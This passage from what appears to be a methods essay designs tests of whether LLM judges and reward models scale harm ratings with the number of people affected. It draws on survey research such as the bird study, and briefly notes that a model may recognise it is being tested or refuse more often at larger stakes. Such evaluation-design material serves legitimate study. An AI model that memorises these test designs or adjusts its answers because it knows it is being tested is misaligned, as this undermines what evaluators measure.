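The same design works for duration if the number of people stays fixed and the harm lasts 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 days. These steps are also tenfold, so the slope can be compared with the one for people. Discounting hardly matters over this range. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm that lasts 1,000 days is still about 935 times as bad as one that lasts a day. This lowers the correct elasticity only from 1 to 0.99.

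The harder problem is finding a harm that stays the same as it lasts longer. Nausea works poorly because a day of it suggests a bad meal, while 1,000 days suggests a serious disease. Losing access to a bank account or having no running water would be better, although these also get worse once people run out of savings or stored water.

Harm per person has no natural unit except in cases such as financial losses, where a tester could use $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per person. Losing $10,000 may be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing $10, because the person could lose their home. If each point on the rating scale means ten times as much harm, a slope above 1 would therefore be reasonable. For injuries, the tester could have clinicians rank four levels of severity, then check only whether the ratings follow the same order.

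A further test combines two dimensions. Ten people without water for 100 days and 1,000 people without water for one day both add up to 1,000 person-days. A judge that rates the first case much higher may be treating long hardship as worse for each person, which is defensible. If it rates them differently only because one number is larger, swapping the order of the numbers in the prompt may reverse the result.

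### Survey problems in model terms

Many of the reasons for flat answers in surveys could also affect a model.

| In a survey | In a model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People doubt that a large programme will work | A rescue of 10,000 people seems less likely to succeed, or a mistake that affects 10,000 seems more likely to be caught | Ask for the chance of success or harm in a separate prompt |
| People value a larger good than the survey describes | The judge assumes that a dose for 10 patients will soon reach many more | Ask how many people the mistake could reach in total |
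| People use a coarser measure | The judge treats 1,000 and 10,000 as "many" | Look for a step instead of a steady rise |
| People respond to a label | The word "outbreak" determines the rating | Use the same labels in every version |
| People have a limited budget | The model names a price that a household can afford | Ask for a harm rating |
| People want different things | Ratings rise in some scenarios and fall in others | Plot the 40 slopes |
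| Researchers discard some answers | The model refuses more often when more people are at risk | Report missing answers for each N |

The first row deserves the most attention because, of all the controls Lopes and Kipperberg used, how likely people thought each oil spill was made the most difference. Controlling for it raised the arc elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.27 to 0.41.

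The slope a judge should have also depends on how likely it estimates the harm to be at each scale. Suppose a judge puts the chance of harm at 50% when the dose is for 10 patients and 5% when it is for 10,000. The number of patients rises a thousandfold, but the expected number harmed rises only a hundredfold, from 5 to 500. If each point on the rating scale means ten times as much harm, the rating should rise by 2 points over three tenfold increases in patients. A judge with a slope of 2/3 is therefore responding fully to the scale.

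Gui and Toubia look for hidden assumptions by having the model fill in a blank. In their study, the blank was the price a customer had paid last time. In the dose scenario, it could be the number of staff who check the dose before a patient receives it. Such checks are useful because, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a model may reconstruct the whole scene when an experimenter changes one detail.

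If the assumed number of checks rises with N, the tester can state the same number in every version. But too many such details can distort the results. When Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of facts about each simulated customer from 14 to 30, the predictions improved at first and then got worse, possibly because the model gave too much weight to facts that real customers ignore. It is safer to run the test both with and without the added detail.

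The wording of the number can also matter. Lopes and Kipperberg cite Ojea and Loureiro's analysis of earlier surveys, which found that people responded more to scope when the survey gave absolute quantities. The scenarios should therefore say "10,000 patients" rather than "2% of patients".

### Models that know the literature

Language models' training data probably includes discussion of the bird study and why it became famous. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of their water-quality scale to make models less likely to recall the survey, but they acknowledge that models may still have learned what answers are expected in such tests.

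This knowledge could push the results in either direction. A model that recognises the bird study might repeat the $80 that people offered, or it might apply the study's lesson and scale its answer with the number of birds. The main test should therefore avoid birds, oil ponds and the numbers 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000. A separate set of prompts could copy the study closely. If the slope on those prompts differs from the slope on new scenarios of the same form, recall is a likely cause.

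A model may also recognise that it is being tested without identifying the specific test. Alexander and Kling compare such a model to survey respondents who don't believe their answers will have any effect. To see whether this affects the ratings, the tester can add a sentence to half of the prompts saying that the hospital will act on the rating.

A tester should record predictions before collecting the results, as Alexander and Kling did for income and for the whole region, so that the predictions can't be chosen afterwards. The tester should also mix all four values of N in the same session and use a dated version of the model where one exists. Alexander and Kling compared some answers that were collected a week apart, and two of the models they tested, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, had undated names, so the developers could have replaced those models in between.

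### Adviser or respondent

A tester who asks a model for prices instead of grades has to choose a role for it. Alexander and Kling had the model advise a household, so that failing a scope test would count as a mistake rather than a matter of taste.

Marks and Vollberg asked the model how it would feel to win or lose, because they wanted its own ratings rather than its predictions about a user. This suits a study of how models assign values, but if the ratings stay flat as the stakes grow, that is hard to call an error. A model also has no income, so the amount it says it would pay may imitate what people say in surveys. If people offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, a model that gives the same figures is insensitive to scope but accurate about people.

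The tester can separate these possibilities by asking the model what a household should pay, what the model itself would pay and what an average person would say. If only the answers to the first question rise with N, the flat answers to the other two probably reflect the role the model was given rather than an inability to use the number. The first question puts the model in the role of an adviser, which is closer to the actual job of a judge that grades harm, since a hospital wants to know which mistakes deserve a pharmacist's attention, not how people would answer a survey.

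### Reading the results

No single slope can identify the cause, but the pattern across conditions can narrow it down.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Flat in separate prompts, rising in a list, and the model can state the number | The model has no reference for judging the number on its own |
| Flat in separate prompts and in a list, and the model can state the number | The instructions or the model's way of grading leave out the number of people |
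| Flat, and the model often misstates the number | The model misread the prompt |
| Flat, and most cases with 10 people already score near the maximum | The scale is too short, so the test is inconclusive |
| Flat, and the stated chance of harm falls as N grows | The model assumes that larger cases have more safeguards |
| Flat on average, with clear rises in some scenarios and falls in others | Opposite responses cancel |
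| Rising as much for an irrelevant number as for the number of people | The model responds to large numbers in general |
| Harm ratings and spelling grades both change with N | Large numbers shift every grade |
| Rising when the model is an adviser, flat when it is a respondent | The model may be imitating survey answers |
| Both reward scores change and the gap stays flat | Only the prompt offset responds to N |
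| The gap between careful and careless answers grows, and the gap between two careful answers doesn't | The reward model's preference for the careful answer depends on the number of people |
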